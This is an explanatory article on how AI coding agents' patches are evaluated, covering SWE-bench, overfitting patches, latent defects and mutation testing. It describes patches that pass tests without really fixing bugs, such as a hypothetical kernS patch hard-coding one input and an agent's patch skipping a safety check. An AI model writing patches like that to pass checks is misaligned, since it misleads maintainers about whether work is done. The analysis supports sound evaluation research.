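# Testing whether AI-written code changes will hold up under larger inputs and later edits

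## How an agent's code change is judged today

A coding agent is a software system built around a large language model. It takes a written request, reads an existing program, edits the program's files and runs commands to see what the edits do. The program is stored in a repository, a folder of source files with a record of every past change to them. The agent produces a patch, which is a proposed set of edits that lists, line by line, what to remove and what to add. On GitHub, the best-known site for hosting repositories, a developer or an agent submits a patch as a pull request. The repository's maintainers discuss it, ask for revisions, and then merge it or turn it down.

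That decision depends largely on tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one its author expected. A repository's tests together are called its test suite. Because tests take few resources to run, researchers who measure coding agents also rely on them. But a patch can pass every test and still fail when inputs grow, when someone edits the surrounding code, or when a user does something nobody thought to try. Researchers have several ways to look for such faults in advance, and they disagree about how common the faults are in agents' work.

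The share of GitHub pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to above 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which draws on GitHub's own figures. People may rewrite a draft before merging it or reject it, so these figures do not measure how much agent-written code ends up in use. But maintainers who face that many drafts will probably rely more on the test run, which makes the problems it misses more serious.

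### One task, from issue to verdict

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the format that later benchmarks have largely kept. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and selected those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a GitHub ticket reporting a bug or requesting a feature) and that changed the repository's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. Each task comes with a reference patch, the solution that human developers wrote and accepted, which some papers call the "gold patch".

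OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a task from SymPy, a computer algebra system written in Python, as an example of a sound task. The issue text describes a crash in `kernS`, a function that turns a string of text into a mathematical expression, when it is given the string `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The error message shows that the code tried to use a variable before giving it a value. The issue also includes the few lines of code needed to reproduce the bug.

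The agent receives this text and a copy of SymPy as it stood just before the developers fixed the bug. A good part of the work is finding the code to change. Jimenez and colleagues counted an average of 438,000 lines of code per repository in the benchmark, while the average reference patch edits 33 lines. The developers who fixed `kernS` also added a line to SymPy's tests requiring that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equal `2*x/(x-1)`. The agent sees neither that line nor the developers' fix.

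Once the agent hands over its patch, the evaluation software restores the repository to its starting state, installs it, adds the developers' new tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. Two lists decide the outcome:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the reference patch and pass after it. They check the behaviour that the issue requested. The test containing the new `kernS` line belongs here.
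- Pass-to-pass tests passed before the change and must still pass. They check that the patch has not broken something that used to work.

An agent resolves a task only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failed test, and a patch that fails to apply scores zero. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. In the original experiments, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of tasks.

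In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is right. For that string, the immediate oracle is the expected value `2*x/(x-1)`, which a SymPy developer typed into the test. The reference patch is an indirect oracle, because Jimenez and colleagues kept only tests that it passes. The developers' choices therefore determine what counts as right even where the issue text left the matter open, and a correct patch that chose differently can fail.

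SWE-bench Verified, one of two later collections that matter for most of the research since, consists of 500 of the original tasks. OpenAI selected them in 2024 after 93 software developers had screened a sample of 1,699 for vague issue texts and tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in 2026, when the best resolve rate was 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the solutions during training and that an audit had found more tests that reject correct work.

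*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public. The changes are larger, with reference patches averaging 107 lines across four files. The benchmark keeps the two kinds of test and adds to each issue a list of requirements and any function names the tests depend on, so that a correct patch does not fail just because it names a function differently.

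### What a pass establishes

A test suite runs the patched program on a finite set of inputs and checks that each result matches the behaviour the maintainers want. The program is correct if its results match that behaviour for every input it may meet. A correct program passes every test, provided the tests' expected values are right, but a program that passes every test may still fail on inputs the suite omits. No suite can include every input to a function like `kernS`, which accepts any string.

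A patch to `kernS` could return the right expression when the string is exactly `(2*x)/(x-1)` and otherwise run the old code. The new test would pass, as would every test that passed before, so the benchmark would record the issue as resolved even though other strings of the same shape would still crash. Few agents would submit anything so crude, but the test alone cannot distinguish that patch from a real fix. OpenAI's annotators nonetheless gave this test the best available rating. The rating scale covered whether the tests would reject valid solutions, and an annotator who thought they would accept invalid ones could say so only in a free-text field.

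A typical verdict depends on a small number of tests. Jimenez and colleagues report that the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, which checks the requested behaviour. Only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the evaluation runs only the test files that the developers edited in the original pull request. It skips tests elsewhere in the repository, even if the patch affects the code they exercise. When Wang and colleagues ran those tests as well, some patches that had counted as resolved failed.

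Tests in a pull request tend to be thin because developers do not set out to specify everything the fix should do. *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually write these tests to confirm that the reported symptom has gone. They also know the code and will read the patch, so a light test may be enough for their purposes.

Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue required changing the output format of a function named `escape()`. A second function, `urlize()`, reverses this escaping before it processes links, so it has to change as well. The developers updated both functions. An agent called Trae updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the developers' tests checked the output of `escape()` but not how `urlize()` handled that output.

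### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers ran into this gap years before language models could edit a repository. By the early 2010s, many were working on automated program repair, which aims to fix bugs without a programmer. The field's best-known tool, GenProg, started from a faulty C program and a test suite that the program partly failed. It generated random variants by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same program, favoured the variants that passed more tests, recombined them, and stopped when one passed every test. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

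Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches GenProg had reported for 55 of 105 defects. They distinguished plausible patches from correct ones, which earlier evaluations had not done. A patch is plausible if it produces the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect, whether or not the suite would have revealed it. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches was plausible. These patches had been accepted because some of the test scripts checked only that the program exited without signalling an error and ignored what it printed. Few of the plausible patches were correct, and GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of the 105 defects.

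Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality, either by removing a block of code or by returning from a function early. Such patches can pass a weak test suite because, when a piece of code makes one test fail and no test covers the other things it does, deleting the code removes the failure without causing another. Some of the deletions removed safety checks and opened security holes.

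The team also built a tool called Kali that could do little except delete code. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. They then reran GenProg with extra tests that exposed each of its wrong patches. It produced no patches, so the better tests had prevented false successes without helping it find real fixes.

In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues called this problem overfitting in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, borrowing a term from machine learning that is still used for it. A patch overfits when it passes the tests used to build it but fails others that the same specification implies, much as a model can match its training data but do badly on fresh data. Measuring this requires two independent test suites for the same program. Smith and colleagues studied 998 distinct buggy versions of six small C programs, submitted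 by students in a programming course. For each program, the instructor had written one suite from the assignment text, and the researchers generated the other with a tool that searches for inputs to exercise every branch of a reference solution.

The researchers let GenProg and a similar tool repair the programs against the instructor's suite, then tested the results on the held-out suite. The median patch passed all of the tests used to build it and 75% of the held-out ones. Suites with lower coverage led to worse patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break behaviour covered by the held-out tests than to repair it. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse than the students. Programs of about 20 lines from a first-year course are very different from SymPy, but the comparison with people is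 still useful because a failure rate for machine-written patches is hard to interpret without a human rate.

SWE-bench scores an agent on held-out tests that it never sees, so the agent cannot fit its patch to them as GenProg did. When Li and colleagues write about "test-suite overfitting" in today's benchmarks, the phrase therefore describes the outcome more than the process. The patch passes the tests but departs from the intended behaviour elsewhere. Everyday use is closer to GenProg's situation, because an agent working in a company's repository can usually run the existing tests and keep editing until they pass.

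Some agents' patches also pass tests by removing functionality, as GenProg's did. Wang and colleagues describe a SymPy issue in which creating a point in the plane with automatic evaluation switched off raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although the coordinates were real. With evaluation off, a helper function returned something Python treats as true whatever the input, so the safety check always raised the error. The developers rewrote the check to test whether the imaginary part is actually nonzero. An agent called CodeStory made the program skip the check whenever evaluation is off, and its patch passed the benchmark's tests. Wang and colleagues then used a language model to generate a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate in that mode. The developers' version correctly raises the error, but CodeStory's accepts the point.

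## What makes a defect latent, and which future changes are foreseeable

CodeStory's SymPy patch was wrong when the agent wrote it, and the fault stayed hidden only because no test exposed it. Other patches are right when a maintainer merges them but go wrong later because the data grows or someone edits a different file. The term "latent defect" covers both cases and means a fault in a change that current checks do not reveal but a plausible future condition would. That condition determines which check could find the fault in time and whether it is fair to call the patch faulty at all.

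### Three ways to remove repeated orders

A small invented example helps to keep the cases apart. A shop's program needs a function that takes a list of orders, removes repeated ones and returns the rest. Two orders count as repeats if they have the same id. The only test passes in orders with the ids [7, 7, 9] and expects [7, 9]. An agent could write the function in any of these ways:

- Version A compares each order with the last one it kept and drops it if the ids match.
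- Version B compares each order with every order it has kept so far.
- Version C stores the ids it has seen in a set, a data structure in which looking up a value takes about the same time however many values it holds. It drops any order whose id is already there.

All three pass the test. Given [7, 9, 7], B and C return [7, 9], but A returns the list unchanged because it compares the second 7 only with the last order it kept, the 9. This never happens in the shop's program, because the only code that calls the function sorts the orders by id first, which puts equal ids side by side.

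Version B has a different weakness, which is that it scales poorly. If no id repeats, it makes n(n−1)/2 comparisons for a list of n orders, which is 4,950 for a hundred orders and about 500 billion for a million.

The shop's test suite gives the same results for A and B, which differ only in whether the code checks only the last order or all of them. Mutation testing adds small faults of this kind, called mutants, to see whether a test suite detects them.

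### Four kinds of latent defect

Some behaviour is already wrong but untested, and a better test run on today's code would find the fault. CodeStory's patch is an example, as is the Django patch that changed `escape()` but left out the matching change to `urlize()`. Version A would be another if a second caller were already passing in unsorted lists and nobody had tested that part of the program.

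Other code works on today's inputs but would fail on likely later ones. Version B works well for a shop with a hundred orders a day. With a million, it would still produce the right list, but perhaps hours too late, which for most purposes is a failure. To find this kind of fault, a tester has to guess what later inputs will look like.

A patch can also work correctly until someone makes a legitimate edit elsewhere. Suppose a developer removes the sort from the caller so that the newest orders appear first. Version A then starts to let repeats through, though the developer is not at fault if nobody had promised to keep the sort. Before that edit, no input to the whole program could reveal the problem, so a check has to call the function directly or change the code around it.

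Finally, code can be correct but hard to change. Suppose an agent pastes the logic of Version C into five places instead of writing one function. If the shop later decides that ids differing only in letter case refer to the same order, a developer has to find and edit all five copies and may miss one. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), a review of 126 studies, lists duplication among the common quality problems for this reason. Duplication is a defect only in a loose sense, since the program's output is correct. The future condition exposes the extra work needed for the next edit, or a mistake in that edit.

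### Dormant and extrinsic bugs

Research on bug histories also uses the term "dormant". *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* (Chen, Nagappan and colleagues, 2014) calls a bug dormant if developers introduced it in one version of a program and nobody reported it until after the next version came out. The study used bug reports from 20 open-source Apache Software Foundation projects and dated each bug by the earliest version its report listed as affected. A median of 33% of the bugs introduced in a version were dormant.

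This definition depends on when someone reports a bug, whatever its cause. A crash on ordinary input can be dormant if few people use the feature. A two-week-old bug can also be dormant if the project releases new versions that often. Still, when one of the researchers classified 357 dormant bugs and 357 others by hand, corner cases and functions called in the wrong order were more common causes among the dormant ones. Some bugs appeared only under heavy load, such as one in the Derby database that occurred when a user tried to build indexes on a table of 18 million rows with many files open. Dormant bugs also needed larger fixes, with a median of 19 changed lines against 10, although developers completed them sooner.

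Dormant bugs are in effect latent defects that someone eventually found. Chen and colleagues' counts exclude faults whose triggering condition never occurs, so the 33% does not estimate how common latent defects are.

In *How Bugs Are Born*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues classify bugs by origin. An intrinsic bug entered through a specific change in the project's recorded history. An extrinsic bug has no such change because its source lies outside the recorded code, for example in a library, an operating system or a new requirement. For instance, the search engine ElasticSearch could download plugins from GitHub until GitHub changed its programming interface, about seven months after ElasticSearch's developers wrote the lines that failed.

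To separate the two, the researchers imagined a "perfect test" for each bug, which could run on every earlier state of the code under the requirements and dependencies of that time. Nobody can build such a test, so they worked out by hand what it would have shown for 116 bugs. They judged 9% of the bugs in ElasticSearch to be extrinsic, and 21% of those in Nova, a part of the cloud platform OpenStack. They could not decide about another 15% in ElasticSearch and 12% in Nova.

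Whether a bug is intrinsic or extrinsic is a different question from whether it is latent, as Version A shows. If one of the shop's own developers removes the sort, the bug is intrinsic, and the edit to the caller counts as the change that introduced it. If the orders arrive already sorted from a supplier's system and the supplier stops sorting them, the same failure is extrinsic. Neither label identifies the patch that contained Version A as the source, although that patch was the fragile part in both cases. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues also left out reports of hypothetical future bugs because nothing had yet gone wrong. That makes sense in a study of past failures, but a search for latent defects deals largely with such cases.

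Complaints that coding agents are brittle are sometimes about the model and not its patches. A researcher can measure a model's robustness to wording by rephrasing the request, having the model write a new patch each time and comparing the results. To measure a patch's robustness, the researcher keeps the patch fixed and changes the inputs or the surrounding code. A model that wrote Version A for every phrasing would be consistent, even though all of its patches would break once the sort was removed. A model that wrote Version C for one phrasing and nonsense for another would be unreliable, but the Version C patch would be no worse for it. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which performance fell when task descriptions left things out. Such findings are a reason to write requests carefully, but they do not show whether a given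 patch will last.

### Is Version A defective?

If the function's documentation requires a list sorted by id, Version A is correct, and any caller that passes an unsorted list is at fault. A is then arguably the best of the three versions, because it needs to store only one id. But a developer who edits the caller may never read the function's documentation. An extra line that stops the program when ids arrive out of order would expose a mistake that might otherwise go unnoticed.

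The sort may instead be an accident. Perhaps the caller sorts only because one page of the shop's website lists orders by id. Something similar happened in glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use. Its sorting function, `qsort`, usually left equal items in their original order, a property called stability, though the C standard does not require this. In October 2023, a change to the library's code (Zanella 2023, *stdlib*) replaced the sorting method with one that is not stable. Five weeks later, Zanella proposed restoring the old method because multiple programs seemed to expect stability. The glibc developers restored it, along with a fallback method that should rarely run. The fallback is not stable either, and they warned that programs needing stability would "still be subject to this latent issue".

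*Software Engineering at Google* calls this tendency Hyrum's Law. With enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of an interface, whatever its documentation promises. The book's example is the order in which a program reads items out of a hash table, the structure behind most sets. It treats relying on that order as fine in short-lived code if nothing the code depends on will change, and as incorrect in code that may live indefinitely. By that standard, Version A is acceptable in a script that someone will run once today, but it is a latent defect in a billing system.

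It is worse if nobody knows that the function depends on the sort. The program behaves as before, but neither the developer who removes the sort nor the reviewer has any reason to look at Version A. Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers in which unconfirmed assumptions were among the faults in generated code that respondents found hard to diagnose.

Version A is supposed to remove repeated orders, and nothing limits it to sorted lists, but it fails today when called directly with [7, 9, 7]. In code meant to last, it is therefore defective unless someone has documented the sort, and not knowing about the sort doesn't change that. Whether the sort is accidental or unknown mainly affects how soon a developer is likely to remove it.

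### When a change is foreseeable

Almost any program would break under some conceivable future change. Unless the definition limits which changes count, almost every patch has a latent defect and the term is useless.

Patel and colleagues needed such a limit for a benchmark built from pairs of pull requests, in which the later one fixes a defect that the earlier one introduced. They keep a pair if the fix concerns an edge case that an agent could have anticipated. They discard it if the later pull request adds a feature or reverses a deliberate decision for policy reasons, since an agent cannot foresee that a maintainer will change their mind. The benchmark's main measure, the foresight resolve rate, is the share of tasks in which an agent does the work of the original pull request and avoids the defect that the later one fixed.

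Where they had to infer from the code's history which change caused a defect, they also ask whether a careful reviewer, knowing only what existed at the time, would have called the code wrong. One of their examples is a line that applies a network timeout with the condition `if timeout:`. Python treats zero as false, so the program silently ignores a timeout of zero, which a careful reviewer could have noticed. In another example, a function named `decode()` suited all its callers until a later commit changed how they had to call it, so the reviewer would have had no complaint about the original. A language model makes these judgments and can see the eventual fix, so hindsight may make some defects look easier to anticipate than they were.

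The firmest evidence that a change is foreseeable is a stated contract, meaning whatever the documentation or specification promises about a piece of code. If a function's contract says it accepts any list of orders, an unsorted list is foreseeable even if nobody has passed one in yet. `qsort` is a harder case because the C standard doesn't promise a stable sort. A programmer who read the standard could foresee that stability might disappear, but a glibc developer could mistakenly conclude from the same text that removing it was harmless. A contract determines which changes other people may make, but predicting the damage requires looking at how people actually use the code.

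Repository history is further evidence of which changes people make. If developers have rewritten the caller's sort three times in a year, a fourth rewrite is foreseeable. History is less useful for events without precedent. ElasticSearch's installation script gave everything in its configuration folder the same access permissions, which worked until the folder contained subfolders, because those need different permissions. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues class this bug as extrinsic, because the line was right when its author wrote it. But folders often come to contain other folders, so the change was foreseeable from general knowledge, even if not from the project's history, and a careful reviewer might well have asked about it.

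Growth is often easier to predict, because usage records show it. If the number of orders doubles every year, a test at several times today's volume is reasonable. It is harder to judge whether the Derby failure was foreseeable. Databases are meant to hold large tables, so 18 million rows should have been expected, but the failure also involved many open files. Known growth justifies testing with larger inputs, but it doesn't show what other unusual conditions will occur at the same time.

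Past failures can also suggest future ones. Zhong and Meng (2018) cite earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that bugs can be repetitive. But it is hard to decide which failures count as similar. For example, Nova failed on Windows Server 2012, which had introduced a new way of presenting a machine's memory layout to its virtual machines. Software often has trouble with new operating systems, so some failure was predictable, but that alone would not have helped anyone predict this one. A past failure is good evidence only if it is specific enough to suggest a test that a developer could have written at the time.

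That requirement also makes sense for the other kinds of evidence. It is unfair to hold a failure against the patch if nobody could have written the test, including its correct output, with the information available at the time.

### A weighted survival score

Since foreseeability comes in degrees, an evaluator may want to count likely changes more heavily than remote ones. A weighted survival score does this. The evaluator lists a set of perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the input, the surrounding code or the environment. Each perturbation d receives a weight w(d) according to how much it matters, and the weights add up to 1. The score is then

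score = Σ w(d) × 1[the patched code passes the checks valid after d]

where the sum runs over all the perturbations, and the last factor is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The words "valid after d" are there because a perturbation can alter what counts as right. If the shop decides that `ab12` and `AB12` are the same order, an old test that expects the function to keep both is no longer valid.

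The following calculation uses invented weights for illustration. A list of a million orders has a weight of 0.5, a caller that no longer sorts has 0.3, and ids that differ only in letter case have 0.2. The check on a million orders includes a time limit because Version B would eventually pass without one.

| Perturbation | Weight | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million orders | 0.5 | passes | fails | passes |
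| Unsorted caller | 0.3 | fails | passes | passes |
| Ids that differ only in letter case | 0.2 | fails | fails | fails |
| Score | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With these perturbations, Version C passes every check that A or B passes, so it scores at least as high as either of them under any weights. Whether A or B scores higher depends entirely on the weights. For a shop with few orders and a caller that developers rewrite every month, weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 might be more realistic. A would then score 0.1, B 0.7 and C still 0.8.

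The choice of perturbations matters just as much. If the shop began to use ids such as `["north", 7]`, Version C would stop with an error because a Python set cannot hold a list, while A and B would still work. If that perturbation replaced the one about letter case, and the weights were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, A would score 0.9, B 0.5 and C 0.6. An evaluator who picked the perturbations and weights after reading the patches could produce almost any ranking, so evaluators should fix both beforehand.

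The score is also not the probability that a patch will survive. Suppose the original weights were the chances of each change happening within a year, independently of the others. Version A would have a 56% chance (0.7 × 0.8) of surviving the year, since it would need the caller to keep sorting and the letter-case problem not to arise. The chances for B and C would be 40% and 80%.

### The objection that nobody will need it

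Many programmers would say that all this encourages waste. The slogan for this objection, "You aren't gonna need it" (YAGNI), comes from Extreme Programming, a software development method that dates from the 1990s. Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, describes four drawbacks of building for a presumed need. The team spends effort on something it may never use. It delays other features that would be useful sooner. The added complexity slows every later edit, and if the guess was slightly off, someone has to repair the result. Fowler also cites an analysis at Microsoft in which only a third of new features improved the measures they were meant to improve. Programmers call code built for a presumed need speculative generality, a term that the writer of XP123's *Speculative Generality* first saw in the 1999 book *Refactoring*.

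Coding agents make this objection more pressing. Beck's *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About* argues that an agent can write a speculative framework with almost no effort, but the team must still work around it and will understand it less well. Beck, who coined the slogan, discloses that a language model wrote that part of the essay.

The survival score is open to the same criticism because it does not penalise extra code. An agent could raise its score by defending against every perturbation an evaluator might list, even if nobody would want to maintain the resulting patch. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also does not penalise unnecessary defensive changes.

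But preserving a contract is different from adding a feature. Fowler applies the slogan only to capabilities for features that are not yet in use, and only where they add complexity now. He exempts work that keeps the code easy to modify. Version C only does what the function is already supposed to do, and it is hardly longer than Version A. An option to ignore letter case would add a capability that does nothing while every id is a number. If ids later include letters and the shop treats `ab12` and `AB12` as different orders, switching the option on could delete a customer's purchase. Hodges and Jeffries report regrets consistent with this distinction in *You Arent Gonna Need It*, an early wiki page on the slogan. The contributors sometimes wished they had engineered their existing work better, but never that they had added things for later use.

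This reply depends on what the contract covers. If the documentation requires a sorted list, replacing Version A with Version C uses memory to handle a case that the contract excludes. The objection then holds, and a caller that passes an unsorted list should have a weight of zero. Some provisions are worth making early even though no contract requires them. *PAGNIs* (Willison, 2021) makes an exception to the slogan for things that would be much harder to add later, such as a record of when the program created each entry. A shop that never stored the dates of its orders cannot recover them by editing the code.

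## Mutation testing: would the tests notice a mistake?

The shop's only test calls the function with [7, 7, 9] and expects [7, 9], and all three versions of the function pass. Mutation testing measures this kind of weakness in a test suite. A tool makes many copies of a program, puts one small fault into each, and runs the suite on every copy. If all the tests pass on a faulty copy, the suite would probably miss a similar mistake in a real patch.

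The result measures how well the tests catch mistakes. It helps in judging the patch only indirectly, because passing a strict test suite is better evidence of correctness than passing a lax one.

### Four mutants of Version C

Version C, which stores the ids it has seen in a set, might look like this in Python:

```python
def remove_repeats(orders):
    seen = set()
    kept = []
    for order in orders:
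        if order.id not in seen:
            seen.add(order.id)
            kept.append(order)
    return kept
```

A mutation tool starts with code that passes its tests and applies mutation operators, which are rules for making small edits, such as deleting a condition or replacing `<` with `<=`. Each edited copy is a mutant. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the suite has killed it. If all the tests pass, the mutant survives. Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test could kill them. Testers call these equivalent mutants and leave them out of the mutation score:

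mutation score = killed / (total − equivalent)

Here are four mutants of Version C, with the ids that each returns for the shop's test.

| Mutant | Result for [7, 7, 9] | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the `if` condition and keep every order | [7, 7, 9] | Killed |
| Negate the condition (`in` for `not in`) | [ ] | Killed |
| Remember only the last id (`seen = {order.id}` for `seen.add(order.id)`) | [7, 9] | Survives |
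| Swap the lines that call `add` and `append` | [7, 9] | Equivalent |

The suite kills two of the three mutants that count, so its score is 2/3. The surviving mutant behaves like Version A because it compares each order only with the last one it kept. Adding a second test with input [7, 9, 7] and expected output [7, 9] kills that mutant and raises the score to 3/3. The suite would then also reject Version A if an agent submitted it.

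A full mutation score doesn't rule out slow code or unhandled cases. Replacing the set with a list would make Version C as slow as Version B, but the function would return the same orders, so only a test with a time limit could kill that mutant. Version C also has no code that handles letter case, so mutating its lines is unlikely to prompt anyone to test `ab12` against `AB12`.

Many teams instead measure coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests run. This takes much less computing, but a line counts as covered even if no test checks its effect. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a model-written test suite that covered every line and branch of one Java function but had a mutation score of 4%.

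They also describe a function that checks dates and rejects any day in April for which `day < 1`. A mutant changes the condition to `day <= 1`, so it wrongly rejects 1 April. The model tended to test day 0, which both programs reject, and days well inside the month, which both accept. Only a test for 1 April kills the mutant. When the researchers listed the surviving mutants in the prompt and let the model try repeatedly, mutation scores reached 89.5% and 89.1% on two sets of Java functions. These scores are percentages of all the mutants, including any equivalent ones, so 100% may have been out of reach.

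### From good tests to a correct patch

Mutation testing dates from the 1970s. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that catch simple errors often catch much more complex ones, and named this the coupling effect. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) set out a second assumption, the competent programmer hypothesis, which says that a programmer who understands the task writes a program that is correct or nearly so.

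Together, the two assumptions would let a tester infer that a patch is correct. Suppose that a patch passes every test, that the tests' expected values are right, and that the tests kill every non-equivalent program close to the patch. If the patch were wrong, then by the competent programmer hypothesis one of those close programs would be correct. The tests kill that program, so its result must differ from the patch's on some test input. But the patch passed every test and the other program is correct, so their results can't differ on any test input. Nobody can run all the programs close to a patch, but if the coupling effect holds, tests that kill the simplest mutants will also kill the rest.

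Version B gives the correct result and is close to Version A, so it can serve as a mutant of A. To kill it, a developer needs an input on which the two differ, such as [7, 9, 7], and must write down the correct result, [7, 9]. Version A fails this new test. A simpler mutant of A compares each order with the first one kept instead of the last. The input [7, 9, 7] would kill this mutant and also expose A's fault, but [7, 9, 9] would kill it without exposing the fault. Whether the simpler mutant leads the developer to the fault therefore depends on which input they choose.

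Budd and colleagues studied the coupling effect in decision tables, whose rules list combinations of yes-or-no conditions and the actions each combination triggers. They proved that, under certain assumptions, tests that kill every mutant with one changed entry also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. One assumption is that no two rules trigger the same actions. Without it, the result can fail. In their example, eight test inputs kill all the mutants of one table but do not distinguish it from a second table that behaves differently.

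The researchers also ran "beat the system" experiments on 11 real programs with 25 known errors. They asked an expert in mutation testing to defeat their Fortran mutation tool by finding test data that killed all of a faulty program's mutants while the program itself gave only correct results. The expert failed for 20 of the 25 errors, which means that killing the mutants would have exposed them. By the researchers' count, testing every branch would have caught only 8.

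One of their examples, a statistics routine, shows how killing a mutant can expose an unrelated fault. The routine used the wrong element of an array to set the number of intervals in a frequency table. To kill a mutant on a different line, a tester had to supply an upper bound below 1. The faulty line then set the number of intervals to zero or less, and the program tried to use an array position that did not exist.

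Ten of the 25 errors were missing code, such as an absent clause in a condition or an unhandled special case. The experiment caught 7 of these 10 and 13 of the other 15. These numbers are small, but it makes sense that missing code is harder to find, because a mutation operator can only edit existing code.

This limitation matters for agents' patches. When Trae changed Django's `escape()` but not `urlize()`, no mutant of the lines it had edited could add the missing change. Mutating the developers' reference patch would have worked better. A mutant that undid only the change to `urlize()` would have passed the developers' tests, as Trae's patch did, and shown that a test was missing. SWE-ABS, a project that strengthens benchmark tests, uses deliberately faulty patches for a similar purpose.

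The competent programmer hypothesis is also less likely to hold for latent defects than for ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues found that dormant bugs needed larger fixes than other bugs, so the faulty programs were further from correct ones. The hypothesis is about people who understand the task, but an agent that misreads an issue can write tidy code that is far from correct, and its tests for that code may be based on the same misreading.

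### Equivalent mutants and the cost of running them

To compute the exact score, a tester has to know which survivors are equivalent, and no method can always tell. Suppose a function runs some other program and then returns 1, and a mutant runs the same program and then returns 2. The two differ only if the other program finishes. A method that could recognise every equivalent mutant could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. Budd and colleagues concluded that an automatic method that always produced tests able to kill every non-equivalent mutant would also decide equivalence, because a tester could run both programs on those tests and compare the results.

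In practice, people can tell whether most mutants are equivalent, but it takes time. Estimates of how many are equivalent differ widely, and the rate depends heavily on how the mutants are made. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 5% to 20%. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) had a language model write mutants of Android code, examined 381 of them by hand, and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent. In 93 of the mutants, the model had only added a comment announcing a bug and left the code unchanged.

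Foster and colleagues also asked a model to identify the equivalent mutants. It was right about 79% of the mutants it labelled equivalent, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Removing the added comments and discarding copies identical to the original raised these figures to 95% and 96%. Foster and colleagues attribute the high figures mainly to the fact that most of the mutants were either obviously different from the original or obviously the same. Subtler mutants would probably be harder to classify.

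The other obstacle is computing time. Running a ten-minute test suite in full on each of 200 mutants would take about 33 hours. Tools shorten this by running only the tests that reach the mutated line and stopping at the first failure, and a team can limit the mutants to the lines that a patch changes. The choice of operators also affects how many mutants there are. Budd and colleagues note that the number of conceivable mutants could grow exponentially with the length of a program, but the 23 operators in their tool kept it to roughly the number of places where a program uses data, multiplied by the number of distinct data items.

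Even on small programs, much of the work in mutation testing reveals no gaps in the tests. Kiele and colleagues ran mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python, on 164 short programming problems. It took almost two hours to produce and run 2,841 mutants. Only 126 of them (4.4%) passed the original tests but failed a much larger set, which showed that they were real faults the original tests had missed.

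### Mutants written by language models

A rule that replaces `<` with `<=` applies wherever the symbol appears. A language model can instead make a mistake that depends on what the code means. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, give an example in which the model replaced a call to `getRowCount()` with one to `getColumnCount()`. The changed code compiles, and a person could easily make the same mistake. Tests that use a table with as many rows as columns might still pass.

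Their system, SMART, splits the code into short logical pieces. For each piece, it retrieves similar bugs from a collection of 130,000 real ones and shows them to the model as examples. The researchers also trained the models on 13,760 mutants, each of which failed at least one test that also revealed a real bug.

The researchers evaluated SMART on 1,991 real Java bugs from open-source projects and programming contests. For each bug, the models wrote mutants of the corrected code. They then checked whether the tests that reveal the real bug also killed at least one mutant. On average, 92.61% of these tests did, compared with 57.86% for LLMut, an earlier method.

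Part of that gain came from producing more mutants. On the open-source bugs, one small model generated 7,623 mutants with LLMut and 19,971 with SMART, and more mutants make it more likely that a given test will kill one. But the largest model trained for the study generated about the same number with each method, and its figure still rose from 78% to 93%. However, only about 40% of SMART's mutants on the open-source bugs failed any of the tests that reveal the real bug. The others may resemble unrecorded bugs, or they may not resemble real bugs at all.

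Kiele and colleagues gave the model a problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asked for a mutant, a version of the solution with a subtle bug that would still pass those tests. The problems came from two Python sets, HumanEval and MBPP, which average 7.7 and 3 tests per problem. Other researchers had already extended these tests about 80-fold and 35-fold. A mutant succeeded if it passed the original tests and failed at least one of the additional ones.

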